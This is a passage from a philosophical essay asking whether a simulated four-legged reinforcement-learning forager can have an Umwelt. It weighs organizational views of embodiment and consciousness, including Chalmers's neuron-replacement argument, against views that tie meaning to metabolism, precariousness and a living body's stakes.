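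The reward values do have a sign, but they are hard to find in the agent. Abel and colleagues cite a classic result that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. An observer can therefore guess the trained forager's reward from its behaviour only by adding assumptions, such as that the simplest explanation is right. The training history shows what the reward was, and so explains why the forager heads for pellets. But a higher score does not help the forager survive or reproduce, whereas a tick needs blood to lay eggs.

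## The case that only organization matters

A biologist can describe the tick's need for blood as chemistry or as a pattern of dependence, in which some parts of the tick stop working unless other parts supply them. If only the pattern matters, a body that exists as variables in a program could have an Umwelt in every sense that a tick does, as long as the variables depend on one another in the right way. People who hold this view disagree about which pattern an Umwelt requires. The weakest proposed requirement is that a system and its surroundings affect each other, and the strongest is that the system be a copy of a conscious creature down to the single neuron.

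### Embodiment as mutual disturbance

Many robotics researchers in the 1990s held that intelligence needs a physical body. In *On Bots and Bacteria* (1999), Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked what is special about the relation between a body and the world, and answered with a definition that mentions no material. A system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of the environment can disturb the system and some possible states of the system can disturb the environment. The definition draws on what the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called *structural coupling*, a standing relation in which a system and its surroundings can each change the other's state. With time in discrete steps, it becomes a condition on two update rules:

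$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = G(e_t, x_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system and $e$ is the state of its surroundings. The system is embodied if $F$ varies with $e$ and $G$ varies with $x$. The rules $F$ and $G$ may be laws of mechanics or lines of code. On this account, the weight and stiffness of a leg matter only because they change $F$ and $G$.

Ay and Löhr's passive observer and blind actor both fail the test, because in each case influence runs in only one direction. The definition therefore requires Uexküll's closed loop, which Ay and Löhr's definition of an Umwelt does not require.

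The forager passes, but its body can change only which pellets remain, because the arena floor is fixed and its legs go straight through the pellets. Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary more narrowly, which counts the legs as part of the environment. With that boundary, the agent and its environment influence each other at every step.

Quick and colleagues based their model on *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium whose receptors detect nutrient molecules but not the direction they come from. Its flagella effectively have two settings, running, in which the cell swims smoothly, and tumbling, which turns it to a random new heading. Reactions inside the cell keep producing phosphoryl groups, which trigger tumbling when they reach the flagella's motors. Nutrients inhibit this process, so a bacterium that meets more food tends to keep running. Another reaction, methylation, pushes the cell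 back towards tumbling even where food is plentiful. The receptors also cluster and pool their signals when food is scarce, and disperse when it is abundant. Together, these mechanisms let the bacterium follow nutrient gradients over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

Their test program, Phenomorph, has a similar arrangement and moves through web pages. It replaces the signalling reactions with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule. Keywords that the user picks stand in for nutrients, and each page stimulates the automaton in proportion to the keywords it contains. The automaton's overall activity sets the odds that Phenomorph runs or tumbles, two ways of following hyperlinks.

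Phenomorph's own dynamics produced varied responses to pages, but it did not yet achieve *infotaxis*, following information the way a bacterium follows a chemical trail. Quick and colleagues planned to try an abstract parameter space and a physical environment, but they had not yet compared the web with either. The program therefore illustrates their definition without showing that the bacterium's organization functions the same way in a new medium. Even as an illustration it is unclear, because following a link changes which page Phenomorph reads but doesn't change the pages themselves. The program disturbs the web only if its own position counts as part of the web's state.

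Other software of the period did change its surroundings. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, held that a program with no body in the usual sense can be intelligent, but only if it is an autonomous agent structurally coupled to its environment. Such an agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later. One of his examples, Sumpy, operated in a UNIX file system. It sensed by issuing commands such as the one that lists files. It compressed some files, backed up others and put itself to sleep when the machine was busy.

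If Sumpy is embodied, a four-legged forager clearly is too. The harder requirement in Franklin's definition is that an agent have "its own agenda". He traces an agenda to drives that evolution or a designer builds in, and he counts a thermostat's drive to keep a temperature within a range. In this sense, a drive can be the agent's own if it operates inside the agent, as the forager's trained tendency to approach pellets does, even if the agent is no worse off when the drive fails.

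### A rock in the wind

In *Are Robots Embodied?* (2001), Ziemke uses an example from Quick and Dautenhahn themselves to show how little their definition of embodiment excludes. Wind constantly disturbs a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, and the outcrop changes the flow of the air, so the outcrop is embodied under their definition. Few cognitive scientists would regard it as an example of embodied cognition. Riegler, in *When is a cognitive system embodied?* (2002), makes the general complaint that every system is structurally coupled to its surroundings in some sense. Keystrokes disturb a word processor, for instance.

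Quick and colleagues reply that their definition states when interaction is possible, and that embodiment beyond that point comes in degrees. They suggest measuring it by the total complexity of the relation between system and environment over all possible interactions. Factors might include the bandwidth of the channels between the two and the computational power of their joint dynamics. By this measure, the outcrop would be only slightly embodied.

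They did not work out such a measure, and the rock might not score low on one. Turbulent air around a boulder takes far more numbers to describe than the forager's readings and torques do. Requiring feedback doesn't exclude the rock either, since erosion changes its shape and the new shape changes where the wind wears it next. A useful measure would have to count only the disturbances that the system uses, and defining "uses" raises the earlier problem of what makes something an agent.

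By Riegler's own test, a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. The rock fails because it has gained no competence. Computer programs can pass, but Riegler thinks that most AI programs fail, whatever space they inhabit, because people design them explicitly. He borrows the mathematician Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for systems with too many strong interactions to take apart like a watch and too much structure to treat statistically like a gas. A designer can build a watch by fixing its parts and their relations in advance, but a system with organized complexity has to develop in step with its surroundings.

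The result for the forager is mixed. Its policy became competent through training in the arena where it now acts, but a designer supplied its legs, sensor and reward. These show what Riegler calls the "PacMan syndrome", in which artificial agents deal with "food" and "enemies" that make sense only to the programmer. The forager's range sensor already separates pellets from everything else, whereas an animal's ancestors had to arrive at the distinction between food and other things.

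Riegler's test concerns history, which is distinct from organization. If a second forager happened to get exactly the trained forager's weights from a random number generator, the two would behave identically from then on, but only the trained one would have gained its competence in the arena. Anyone who says that only organization matters has to treat them alike.

### Which kinds of embodiment the forager has

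People who disagree about simulated bodies may be using different meanings of "embodied". Ziemke sorts these meanings into five notions, and the last column of the table applies them to the forager.

| Notion | Requirement | The forager |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | System and surroundings can disturb each other | Passes |
| Historical | The embodiment results from a history of such coupling | The policy passes, the body does not |
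| Physical | A physical body, and in a stricter version physical sensors and motors | Fails |
| Organism-like ("organismoid") | A physical body whose form and senses resemble an organism's | Fails, although its shape is right |
| Organismic | A living body | Fails |

If the computer counts as the forager's physical body, then that body stays still while the forager walks in the simulation, and the forager's sensors don't detect it.

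Ziemke defines organism-like embodiment as a special case of physical embodiment, so a simulated animal shape doesn't qualify by definition, however accurate it is. His own example makes this look arbitrary. Researchers studying how crickets locate sounds used a small wheeled robot with two microphones set as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to pick out certain sound frequencies. A simulated cricket with the same spacing and an accurate model of sound waves would get the same benefit, because the benefit comes from geometry.

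The theory behind organismic embodiment is about organization as well as material. Maturana and Varela describe a living thing as *autopoietic*, meaning that its processes produce the components that carry them out, whereas a robot's parts come from a factory. This description does not mention protein, and *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) does not rule out artificial autopoietic systems, perhaps built from self-repairing materials. (This later paper also adds social embodiment, the part that posture and facial expression play in dealing with others, and leaves open whether a computational system could have it.) Someone who thinks only organization matters can therefore accept that an Umwelt requires life but deny that it requires biological material. The disagreement is then over whether variables in a program can produce and maintain one another in Maturana and Varela's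 sense.

### Owning a virtual body

People can feel that something artificial is part of their body. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and the participant may come to feel that the rubber hand is hers. Later experiments extended the effect to virtual bodies. *Embodiment without Body* (Ma, Cognitive Science Society, 2025) takes these results as a reason to define a body by its function, as the boundary across which an agent and its surroundings interact. Such a body may be an avatar in a game or a simulated robot in a physics engine.

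Ma distinguishes two kinds of body ownership. An agent has *functional* ownership if it behaves as the owner of a body would. Such an agent tells its own form apart from its surroundings, uses that form to reach its goals, adapts to damage, attributes sensations to the right source, and may also protect itself. *Phenomenal* ownership is the feeling that this body is mine. Ma proposes that functional ownership could arise in an agent that combines a model of the world with a model of itself to predict how its movements will change what it senses. The paper reports no experiment of its own. It mentions DeepMind's Multimodal Interactive Agent, which combines vision, language and movement in a simulated body, as a system that such designs could build on.

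By these standards the forager owns very little. It uses its legs well, but its training gave it no reason to represent them as its own or to protect them. If someone jammed one of its hinges, the frozen policy would cope only if training had happened to prepare it for similar readings. A simulated agent with a learned model of its own body could do much better, so the forager's failure isn't due to being simulated.

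Ma also considers an agent with a single sense in a world that contains only the kind of stimulus that sense detects. The agent's senses would fit its world perfectly, but it seems wrong to conclude that it must own a body. The example also counts against grading embodiment by how rich the connection is between a system and its surroundings. Owning a body seems to require some way of telling self-caused changes from others, and a richer connection does not provide one.

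The step from the rubber hand to artificial owners is the weak part of the case. Participants in the illusion already have experiences before it begins. The illusion shows that people can feel a rubber or virtual body to be their own, but it leaves open whether an artificial agent could feel this. Ma accepts that a large gap separates functional from phenomenal ownership. Closing it would take an argument that organization determines experience as well as behaviour.

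### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) makes such an argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. He defends a *principle of organizational invariance*, according to which any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same quality. A functional organization specifies a number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on outside inputs. It also specifies how the system's outputs depend on those present states. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. In a brain, the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough.

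The argument starts from the opposite assumption, that a silicon copy of Chalmers, called Robot, has his organization but no experience. A series of imagined cases leads from him to Robot. First, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, taking in electrical and chemical signals and giving out the right ones. Then the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate digitally. The replacements continue until no neurons remain. The organization stays the same at every step, and so does everything the person says.

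Experience is present at one end and, by assumption, absent at the other. If it vanished all at once when a particular neuron was swapped out, the laws of nature would contain a sudden break unlike any that physicists have found, and swapping that neuron in and out would switch a whole field of experience on and off.

The alternative is that experience fades. Joe, halfway along the series, is watching a basketball game. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, as Chalmers would, but by assumption he sees only a tepid pink and a murky brown. His reasoning is intact, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to believe of any rational, conscious being. If experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, it must last to the end of the series, so Robot is conscious.

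A further thought experiment concerns the *kind* of experience. Suppose that Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Somewhere in the series, two cases must differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon installs the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colours "dance", as his experience of an apple changes from red to blue and back. Because his organization is the same in either position, he would not notice this dramatic change even if he were paying full attention.

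In the philosopher John Searle's version of the process, the patient feels her experience shrink, is amazed, and hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system would correspond to her amazement or to any new belief, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. Some real patients are blind and insist that they can see, but their judgment is impaired, unlike Joe's.

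Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. Someone can still accept that Joe is possible, and so that a rational person could be badly wrong about his own experience. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't show that machines can be conscious. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organizational invariance could hold even if the only possible conscious systems were made of neurons, glia and similar cells. The laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the required organization.

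A simulator usually has one program updating many components in turn, and Chalmers adapts the argument to this arrangement. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, each doing one neuron's job. They then take over one another's neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. If the records still affect one another in the original pattern, he thinks the experience remains and belongs to the whole system, not to that person.

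### From neurons to the floor

In Chalmers's thought experiment, parts of the brain are replaced, but the brain stays connected to a body that sends it signals and carries out its movements. To extend the argument to a simulated animal, a defender has to continue the replacement beyond the brain, and each further stage needs a new premise.

The argument can be extended to muscles and sense organs. An engineer could replace a muscle with a motor that gives the same force in response to the same nerve signal and sends back the same information about stretch. This step adds the premise that a muscle affects experience only through the forces and signals it exchanges with everything else. The premise is fairly safe if "signals" includes hormones and whatever else a muscle releases into the blood. Joe's case also supports it, since a woman whose experience dimmed as motors replaced her muscles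 would still call it vivid.

The heart and gut are harder to replace, because they keep the brain alive and a brain made of chips doesn't need blood. The engineer could replace them with an energy store like the one imagined for the forager, a number that shuts the chips down when it reaches zero. This assumes that staying alive matters only as a set of dependencies among states, so that such a number can replace a metabolism.

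Gradual replacement may show that an experiential Umwelt survives when numbers replace a creature's organs, but it can't show the same for an Umwelt in the significance sense. The argument works because it is absurd for a rational person to be wrong about everything she *feels*, whereas rational people are often wrong about what is *good for them*, as when they misjudge their own health. If food gradually stopped being good for the creature during the replacement, the creature would go on judging that food was good for it, and would be making an ordinary mistake. Showing that an Umwelt in the significance sense survives needs a separate argument about what makes something good or bad for a creature.

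Finally, the body and everything it touches have to enter the program together, because a computed leg cannot push against a physical floor. The signals that reach the brain can stay the same, and as Rosas and colleagues showed for simulated test worlds, an agent cannot tell two worlds apart if they give it the same interface. Still, this step requires that the number for the foot's position *causes* the change in the number for the floor's force, rather than merely describing such a cause. It also requires that a creature can keep its Umwelt when the objects in it change from physical things to computed ones. The philosopher Ned Block holds that a brain that formed by chance in the right state would have the same felt experience as an ordinary one, though the experience would not represent the same things. Since an Umwelt is a world of things to perceive and act on, one could agree with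 Block about the felt experience and still deny that the Umwelt survives.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only copies of conscious creatures. It would apply to a complete simulation of a particular person in her surroundings, and perhaps to a complete simulation of a tick, if ticks have experiences. Chalmers's argument removes the objection that variables are the wrong material for experience, but it gives no reason to think that the forager experiences anything, because the forager isn't a copy of any creature.

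### Whether a simulator could be the vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat, kept alive without a body while a computer stimulates its nerves. They usually use the story to suggest that the brain alone is enough for experience. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask what someone would have to build to make the setup work.

The brain needs blood or a similar fluid, a pump to circulate it, and a system to remove waste and replace oxygen, glucose and much else. Active regions need more blood immediately, so the supply has to respond to local demand from moment to moment. That demand depends largely on activity the brain generates itself, and no outside operator could assess it in time. The brain and its support system therefore have to regulate each other.

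Stimulating the brain is no easier. A device would have to drive every fibre of the optic nerve and synchronize perfectly with the brain's own commands to move the eyes. Playing back a recording would fail, because the brain is so sensitive to small differences that its activity would soon diverge from the activity the recording was meant to match. Each stimulus also upsets the brain's chemical balance, and the support system has to compensate immediately. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain must control its own sensory and motor equipment, which they say should be "real (synthetic, not virtual)".

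Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a vat able to keep a brain conscious would amount to a body. This body would be a system with the right functional organization, one that sustains itself and controls its own exchange with the outside world. They agree with Chalmers that it need not be made of the same material as a biological body, but they reject the idea that the brain's organization alone can explain consciousness. A defender of organizational invariance can respond by enlarging the organization to include the blood supply, the hormones and the limbs.

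A simulator could do part of the vat's work for a living brain. Unlike a recording, it could compute what the eyes would see after each movement the brain commanded, and send the result to a stimulator on the optic nerve. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Dennett's view that this calculation would be too much for even the fastest computer, which is an objection about computing power. But keeping the brain alive would take a physical device, however much computing power the simulator had, because a variable that represents oxygen cannot oxygenate a neuron.

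If the brain is also simulated, its need for oxygen is a variable that another variable can meet. The forager's simulator models no such need. The policy controls the movements of the legs, so the forager has half of what Thompson and Cosmelli require of a body. But the joints never wear out, and the policy keeps running whether or not the forager eats. A richer program could give the controller a circulation that it had to regulate and that kept it running in turn. If only functional organization matters, it is hard to see why this would not be a body. Thompson and Cosmelli's phrase "not virtual" suggests that they would disagree, but their reasons for it concern what a living brain needs. To exclude the simulated case, they would need to show that a system can sustain itself only by doing physical work to keep its own material together.

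## The case that an Umwelt needs a living body with something to lose

Some writers in Uexküll's tradition think that only a living subject can have an Umwelt, and that without such a subject a functional circle is only a control loop. In their view, the kind of organization a program can copy is not enough. Their main argument is that nothing can matter to a thing unless it has something to lose. Most of them apply this view to physical robots as well as simulated ones.

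### Two arguments about a mechanical tortoise

In *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, Emmeche (2001) gives the arguments on both sides. His example is Elmer, a mechanical tortoise that the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described in 1950. Elmer had a photocell, a touch switch, two motors and a circuit with two radio tubes. It rolled towards moderate light and veered away from bright light. When its batteries ran low, it no longer turned away from the bright lamp in its kennel, so it rolled inside and touched a charger.

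The argument that Elmer has an Umwelt rests on two premises. The first is that an Umwelt, in the sense of an experienced world, requires only a circular flow of information between sensors and motors, as in Uexküll's functional circle. The second is that Elmer has such a loop. If both are true, Elmer has an Umwelt, and there is something it is like to be Elmer.

According to the opposing argument, Elmer does have a feedback loop, but the loop doesn't produce experience. In an animal, the functional circle supports an Umwelt because the organism is already an active subject. Only living things are subjects in this way, so Elmer has no Umwelt.

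This argument seems to assume what it should prove. It makes having an Umwelt depend on a hidden capacity that happens to occur only in organisms, rather than on something observers can check. Emmeche admits that the charge is fair "in a sense", but replies that the demand for an observable criterion is also an assumption, which students of experience need not accept. He adds that the argument for Elmer would also apply to James Watt's governor, which cuts the steam when an engine's flywheel turns too fast. The governor has a feedback loop too, and Emmeche finds it absurd to credit it with an experienced world.

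Emmeche also argues that an Umwelt exists only for the subject who has it, so describing a loop from outside cannot establish that an Umwelt exists. He adds that the signs in an animal's Umwelt have a felt quality as well as a function. He calls such signs "qualisigns", the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's word for a quality, such as a feeling of red, that acts as a sign. He doubts that artefacts could have them, but he thinks it depends on their organization and on what their materials can do. In his view, the information processes in a living cell can occur only in the cell's own kinds of molecules.

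We have some reason to believe that other animals have Umwelten, because they resemble us and share our ancestry. A bird's brain, for example, does a similar job to a human brain and has the same evolutionary origin. A robot that behaves like an animal does not share that origin, so Emmeche thinks its behaviour alone does not justify the same inference. He also suggests that only a creature with experiences could move as gracefully as the higher animals do, though he concedes that this may be impossible to verify. In 2001 he pointed out that no machine came close to a human catching a ball on a tennis court. Robots have since beaten amateurs at table tennis, so anyone defending his suggestion must now say either that these robots have experiences or that they still don't move gracefully enough.

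These points don't answer the charge of begging the question. Defining an Umwelt as an experienced world makes it private and felt, but doesn't determine which things have one. The lack of shared ancestry removes one reason to believe that a robot has experiences, but that isn't a reason to believe it has none. Emmeche still needs to explain how something becomes a subject and why machines don't qualify.

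Emmeche gives simulated agents even less credit than he gives robots. Roboticists of the time called a system "situated" if it dealt directly with its surroundings here and now, and "embodied" if it had a body whose actions immediately affected what it sensed. Emmeche allows that a robot in a simulation can count as situated in its virtual surroundings, but calls it "certainly not embodied". The forager's actions do change its readings, but it has no physical body. That can't be the whole reason for denying it an Umwelt, however, because Emmeche doubts that physical robots have one either.

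### Whose rules a machine follows

According to Ziemke and Sharkey, Uexküll held that a machine cannot repair itself because it follows rules made by humans, which only humans can change. An organism contains its own rule, along with the living material needed to repair damage. He also pointed out that a watchmaker makes the hands, springs and wheels first and then fits them together, whereas a newt starts as a single cell and grows its organs outward from there.

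Learning machines fit this description badly. Ziemke and Sharkey describe an experiment in which Husbands and colleagues used artificial evolution to produce controllers that made a robot approach a white triangle and avoid rectangles. The successful controllers often used only two pixels of the camera image. No engineer had written this solution, and the experimenters found it hard to analyse. The forager's weights similarly came from training. If the objection is only that people write a machine's rules, it no longer applies to much of what such machines do.

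Ziemke and Sharkey still think that robots lack a "life-task" of their own, and they use crickets to explain why this matters. A female cricket moves towards the male's calling song in order to mate. Engineers have built a robot that also moves towards the song, but the song can't contribute to any task of the robot's own, so the robot succeeds or fails only in the judgment of the person who built it. This objection is better than the one that robots don't write their own rules, because a tick didn't write her own rules either, but she can fail regardless of anyone's opinion.

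In another 2001 paper, Sharkey and Ziemke named the two conceptions of the body behind this dispute. *Mechanistic embodiment* treats the body as a mechanism that connects sensing to acting, following the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained much animal movement as forced by stimuli. *Phenomenal embodiment* follows Uexküll in treating it as the living body of a subject with its own world. *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (2007), a summary of their paper, places the two at opposite ends of a continuum. The forager has at most mechanistic embodiment.

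*On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002) considers a harder case, a child-sized humanoid robot that grows up among people. It learns the names of a family, their dog and the objects in their house. It plays with the neighbours' children, picks up words its owners never taught it, and perhaps goes to school. Jordan Zlatev, whose proposal Ziemke is extending, sees no good reason to treat meaning as exclusively biological and thinks such a robot might be capable of it. Ziemke disagrees because the robot's body does not grow, its software is separate from its hardware, and neither part produces or maintains itself. The makers of such a robot would have little to do with what its words mean, so Ziemke's case depends on self-production, and he needs to explain why that should make such a difference.

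### The argument from stakes

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, recount the philosopher Hans Jonas's (1903–1993) discussion of a torpedo that seeks its target. The torpedo senses and steers, and an observer can describe it as having a goal. Jonas asked whether anything in it could be the *bearer* of that goal. He concluded that sensing and movement are not enough, and that a "center of concern" has to lie between them.

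Jonas traced this concern to metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter and energy and continually rebuilds its own parts. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off. An organism, he wrote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". It can fail to keep going, so its continued existence is an issue for it. Froese and Ziemke sum up the contrast as "being by being" for the machine and "being by doing" for the organism.

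They trace part of the idea to Kant. Each part of a watch exists for the sake of the others; the spring, for example, is there to turn the wheels. The parts of a tree also *produce* and preserve one another. Kant called a thing organized this way a natural purpose, and its goals come from within.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Jonas's argument to robotics. He holds that a closed loop between sensors and motors is necessary for meaning but not sufficient, because a robot does not care what it is doing. In his account, precariousness and *adaptivity* are also needed to ground meaning. A system is precarious if it would fall apart when it stopped maintaining itself. It is adaptive if it can register whether it is moving towards or away from falling apart, and act accordingly.

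A candle flame illustrates why he needs both. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if the melting stops, so it is precarious. But it doesn't detect when wax is running low and respond. Self-maintenance alone also allows only two outcomes, continuing or ceasing. An adaptive organism can do better or worse while it is still alive, so food can be more or less good for it.

Applied to simulated bodies, the argument runs as follows.

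1. Things matter to a being only if it has to keep itself going and could fail.
2. The computer keeps a simulated body going, whatever that body does.
3. So nothing matters to an agent with a simulated body.
4. A world of significance consists of things that matter to the being whose world it is.
5. So an agent with a simulated body has no world of significance.

Step 4 is a definition, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. The argument concerns Umwelt in the significance sense, so the forager keeps its functional Umwelt even if every step is true. Extending the argument to the experiential sense requires another premise, that only a being to which things matter can have experiences. Emmeche's question was about experience, so the argument can be used to answer the charge against him only if that premise is added.

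### What the forager can lose

Whether step 2 is true depends on what happens to the forager when things go wrong. The table lists four events and what each one changes.

| Event | Variables of the body | Policy | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Torso drops below 0.2 m and the episode ends | No change if frozen; in training, the agent misses later rewards | No damage |
| Starvation (50 s without a pellet) | No effect, as the body has no energy store | No change if frozen, and none in training with REINFORCE | No damage |
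| Reset | Positions and velocities return to the start, and the pellets reappear | No change | No damage |
| Power cut | Lost, unless someone saved the state | Running copy lost, saved file intact | Stops, and can start again |

REINFORCE scales each change in the weights by the reward that followed, so an episode in which the agent finds no pellets leaves the weights unchanged. A stumble that causes a fall also has no effect on them, because no reward comes after it. Newer algorithms often compare the reward with an average, and with these an episode without pellets does change the weights. In both cases, finding nothing to eat does not harm the simulated body.

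Step 2 is therefore nearly true of the forager. The exception is that a fall ends the episode, so the forager's movements partly determine whether its body lasts for 50 seconds or for five. But the designer could delete the line of code that imposes this limit, and the simulator would then keep computing the fallen body with all its variables intact.

To have a stake, it seems, a thing must face a risk that depends at least partly on what it does. A tick faces such a risk, because it eventually dies if it never finds blood. In the forager's case, the only event in the table that stops everything is the power cut, which it can neither cause nor prevent. The events that do depend on its behaviour do it no lasting harm.

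The argument also moves from the body in step 2 to the agent in step 3. The two are inseparable in a tick, because her nervous system dies with the rest of her body. But the forager's policy survives every reset of its body, and a designer could attach a damaged body to an intact policy or the reverse. Anyone defending the forager has to say whether the body or the policy has something to lose, given that the body has no preferences and the policy doesn't wear out.

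Step 1 is harder to test, because the forager can't serve as a counterexample unless something already matters to it. Another possible counterexample is a creature that feels pain but can't be killed or injured. Its pain would surely be bad for it, even though it has no need to keep itself going. If such a creature is possible, experience can make things matter without any threat to survival, and step 1 is false. A defender of step 1 can reply that pain evolved as a warning of damage, so an invulnerable creature would never have come to feel it. But that reply only concerns how pain arose on Earth, and doesn't show that pain requires vulnerability.

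Jonas's contrast between machines and organisms also has exceptions. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out until their metabolism practically stops, then revive when they get wet. A dried tardigrade exists while "at rest", as a machine does. A defender of Jonas could reply that nothing matters to the tardigrade until it revives, but would then be distinguishing organisms by what they do while active and could no longer claim that they exist only by keeping going.

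Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that the grounding of meaning in metabolism does not follow by strict logical necessity and does not explain why there is something it is like to be a living thing. They recommend judging the claim by how well it makes sense of life and mind as a whole. By that standard, the argument from stakes explains very well why blood is good for a tick and why pellets do not benefit the forager. It is much less convincing as a proof that nothing could matter to a thing without a metabolism.

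### What a robot with a battery has

Suppose an engineer builds the forager's body out of metal and plastic, loads the trained policy and gives the robot a battery. The robot's actions now affect how long it can keep running, in ways that the simulated forager's do not. Walking uses up energy, so the robot will stop if it wanders without finding its charger. A broken leg stays broken until someone mends it, and each step wears the joints a little.

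Elmer already had some of this in 1950. Its return to the kennel looks like a hungry animal's return to food, and Elmer met a simple version of Di Paolo's adaptivity because its response to light changed before its batteries were empty. But Elmer still existed after its batteries ran out completely. Someone could recharge it a week later and it would move as before, whereas food can't revive an animal that has starved to death.

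Neither robot builds itself, and charging, the equivalent of eating, doesn't turn electricity into new legs. The robot and the simulated forager therefore both fail Jonas's test. Anyone who grants an Umwelt to the robot but not to the forager must be relying on something other than metabolism, such as the wear on the robot's joints.

Wear alone is a poor candidate for something to lose. Car tyres wear out through driving, and nobody thinks that the road matters to the car. A battery level that guides behaviour is a better candidate, but a programmer can add one to the forager with a few lines of code. Whether simulated energy and damage can create real stakes depends on how the program makes them work. Any difference in kind between the two machines has to be that the robot's losses are physical and the forager's are computed, and why that would matter needs a separate argument.

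### Resets and metabolism

People who say that a simulated agent has nothing to lose may be making either of two arguments. The *argument from resets* is that the agent never loses anything for good, because the program can always restore its body. The *argument from metabolism* is that the agent does not produce and maintain itself. One argument can apply to an agent when the other does not.

| Case | Can lose its existence for good | Produces and maintains its own parts |
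|---|---|---|
| The forager | No, while copies exist | No |
| A forager whose only copy is deleted after its first fall | Yes | No |
| A robot whose only copy of the policy burns with it | Yes | No |
| A tick | Yes | Yes |
| An imaginary tick that a machine can restore from a record after death | No | Yes |

The argument from resets is easy to rebut. If a designer deletes every copy of the policy after the forager's first fall, the forager can no longer be restored, but this hardly makes standing upright matter to it. Nothing in the policy responds to the threat of deletion, and the forager would behave the same way in the second before deletion whether or not the copies existed.

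The restorable tick raises the opposite problem. While she lives, she digests blood and uses it to make eggs, and a lack of blood damages her as it would any other tick. It would be odd if blood stopped being good for her because a separate machine held a record of her molecules.

One might object that the machine would make a new tick, so the first one still has her life to lose. But then a reset should also count as making a new body for the forager, and the old body perishes in every fall. The argument from resets works only if the forager's body survives a reset. If restoring a thing preserves it, the restorable tick survives too, so she has no existence to lose, even though blood is still good for her.

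Being easy to copy or reset can change what matters to a creature that already has concerns. Many human concerns, such as the fear of death, depend on believing that a loss is permanent. A creature that knew it had backups might reasonably stop worrying about death while still disliking injury. But the possibility of resets doesn't determine whether a creature has any concerns at all, and the relevant argument for that question is the one from metabolism.

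### The patient on life support

A patient in intensive care may be unable to move and depend on a ventilator, a feeding tube and a dialysis machine, which keep him alive whatever he does. His pain and his daughter's voice still matter to him, so step 2 is not enough to show that nothing matters to a being.

The defender of metabolism can rightly answer that although machines supply the patient's oxygen and remove his waste, his cells still use the oxygen to rebuild themselves. He therefore maintains himself in Jonas's sense, even though his behaviour no longer helps. The forager has nothing like these cells, since the simulator recalculates every joint angle and no part of the body helps keep any other part in existence.

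This answer makes the argument rest on chemistry inside cells, which goes on in much the same way in a patient who is awake and one in a deep coma. The argument began with the more attractive idea that food matters to an animal because the animal has to go and get it. His cells also don't explain why *this* voice matters to him. A defender could say that his concerns developed during a life in which he did have to look after himself. But then a history of self-maintenance counts as well as present metabolism, and a person born on life support would be a difficult case.

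Metabolism may also be too broad a criterion for an Umwelt. Bacteria and moulds metabolize, and on Di Paolo's account a bacterium that swims towards sugar has a simple world of significance. Emmeche also requires life but does not think it is enough. He follows Uexküll's son Thure in holding that single-celled creatures exchange signs with their surroundings but lack a genuine Umwelt because they have no nervous system. The two views are compatible if Di Paolo is describing significance and Emmeche is describing experience.

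### Reward as a stake

Perhaps the forager's reward gives it something to lose. Training preserves what earns reward and alters the rest, so one could say the policy is under threat whenever it fails.

Under REINFORCE, it makes more sense to say that reward shapes a policy than that the policy survives by earning it. As the row for starvation shows, a policy that collects nothing finishes the episode unchanged, while one that collects eight pellets has its weights revised throughout. If survival for a policy means staying the same, collecting pellets threatens it more than starving does.

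Artificial evolution comes closer to putting a robot's survival at stake. Ziemke and Sharkey recount a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which robots drive around on a table and some fall off. At about the same rate, someone picks up a robot still on the table and copies it, with small errors. Over time the table fills with robots that are good at staying on it. A robot that falls is permanently removed, and its behaviour determines whether it falls. Still, a robot near the edge may contain nothing that registers the danger. Emmeche makes a related point about animals, saying that natural selection cannot "see" pain. Selection would favour an unfeeling creature just as much if it withdrew from injury equally fast.

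A designer might instead feed the reward back to the agent, or give it inputs that represent hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot of this kind, built by Domenico Parisi, and say that its "thirst" is at best a metaphor. In their view, adding a value signal to a controller only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated, and the observer labels the signal "thirst".

As it stands, this objection would also count against animals. Thirst in a mammal depends on signals in nerves and blood, which a scientist could also describe as a complicated path from sensors to muscles. For Froese and Ziemke, the difference must be that the mammal will die without water, whereas nothing happens to the robot whatever the value of its thirst input. Their case against reward therefore depends on the argument from metabolism and adds little to it.

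### Seth on consciousness and life

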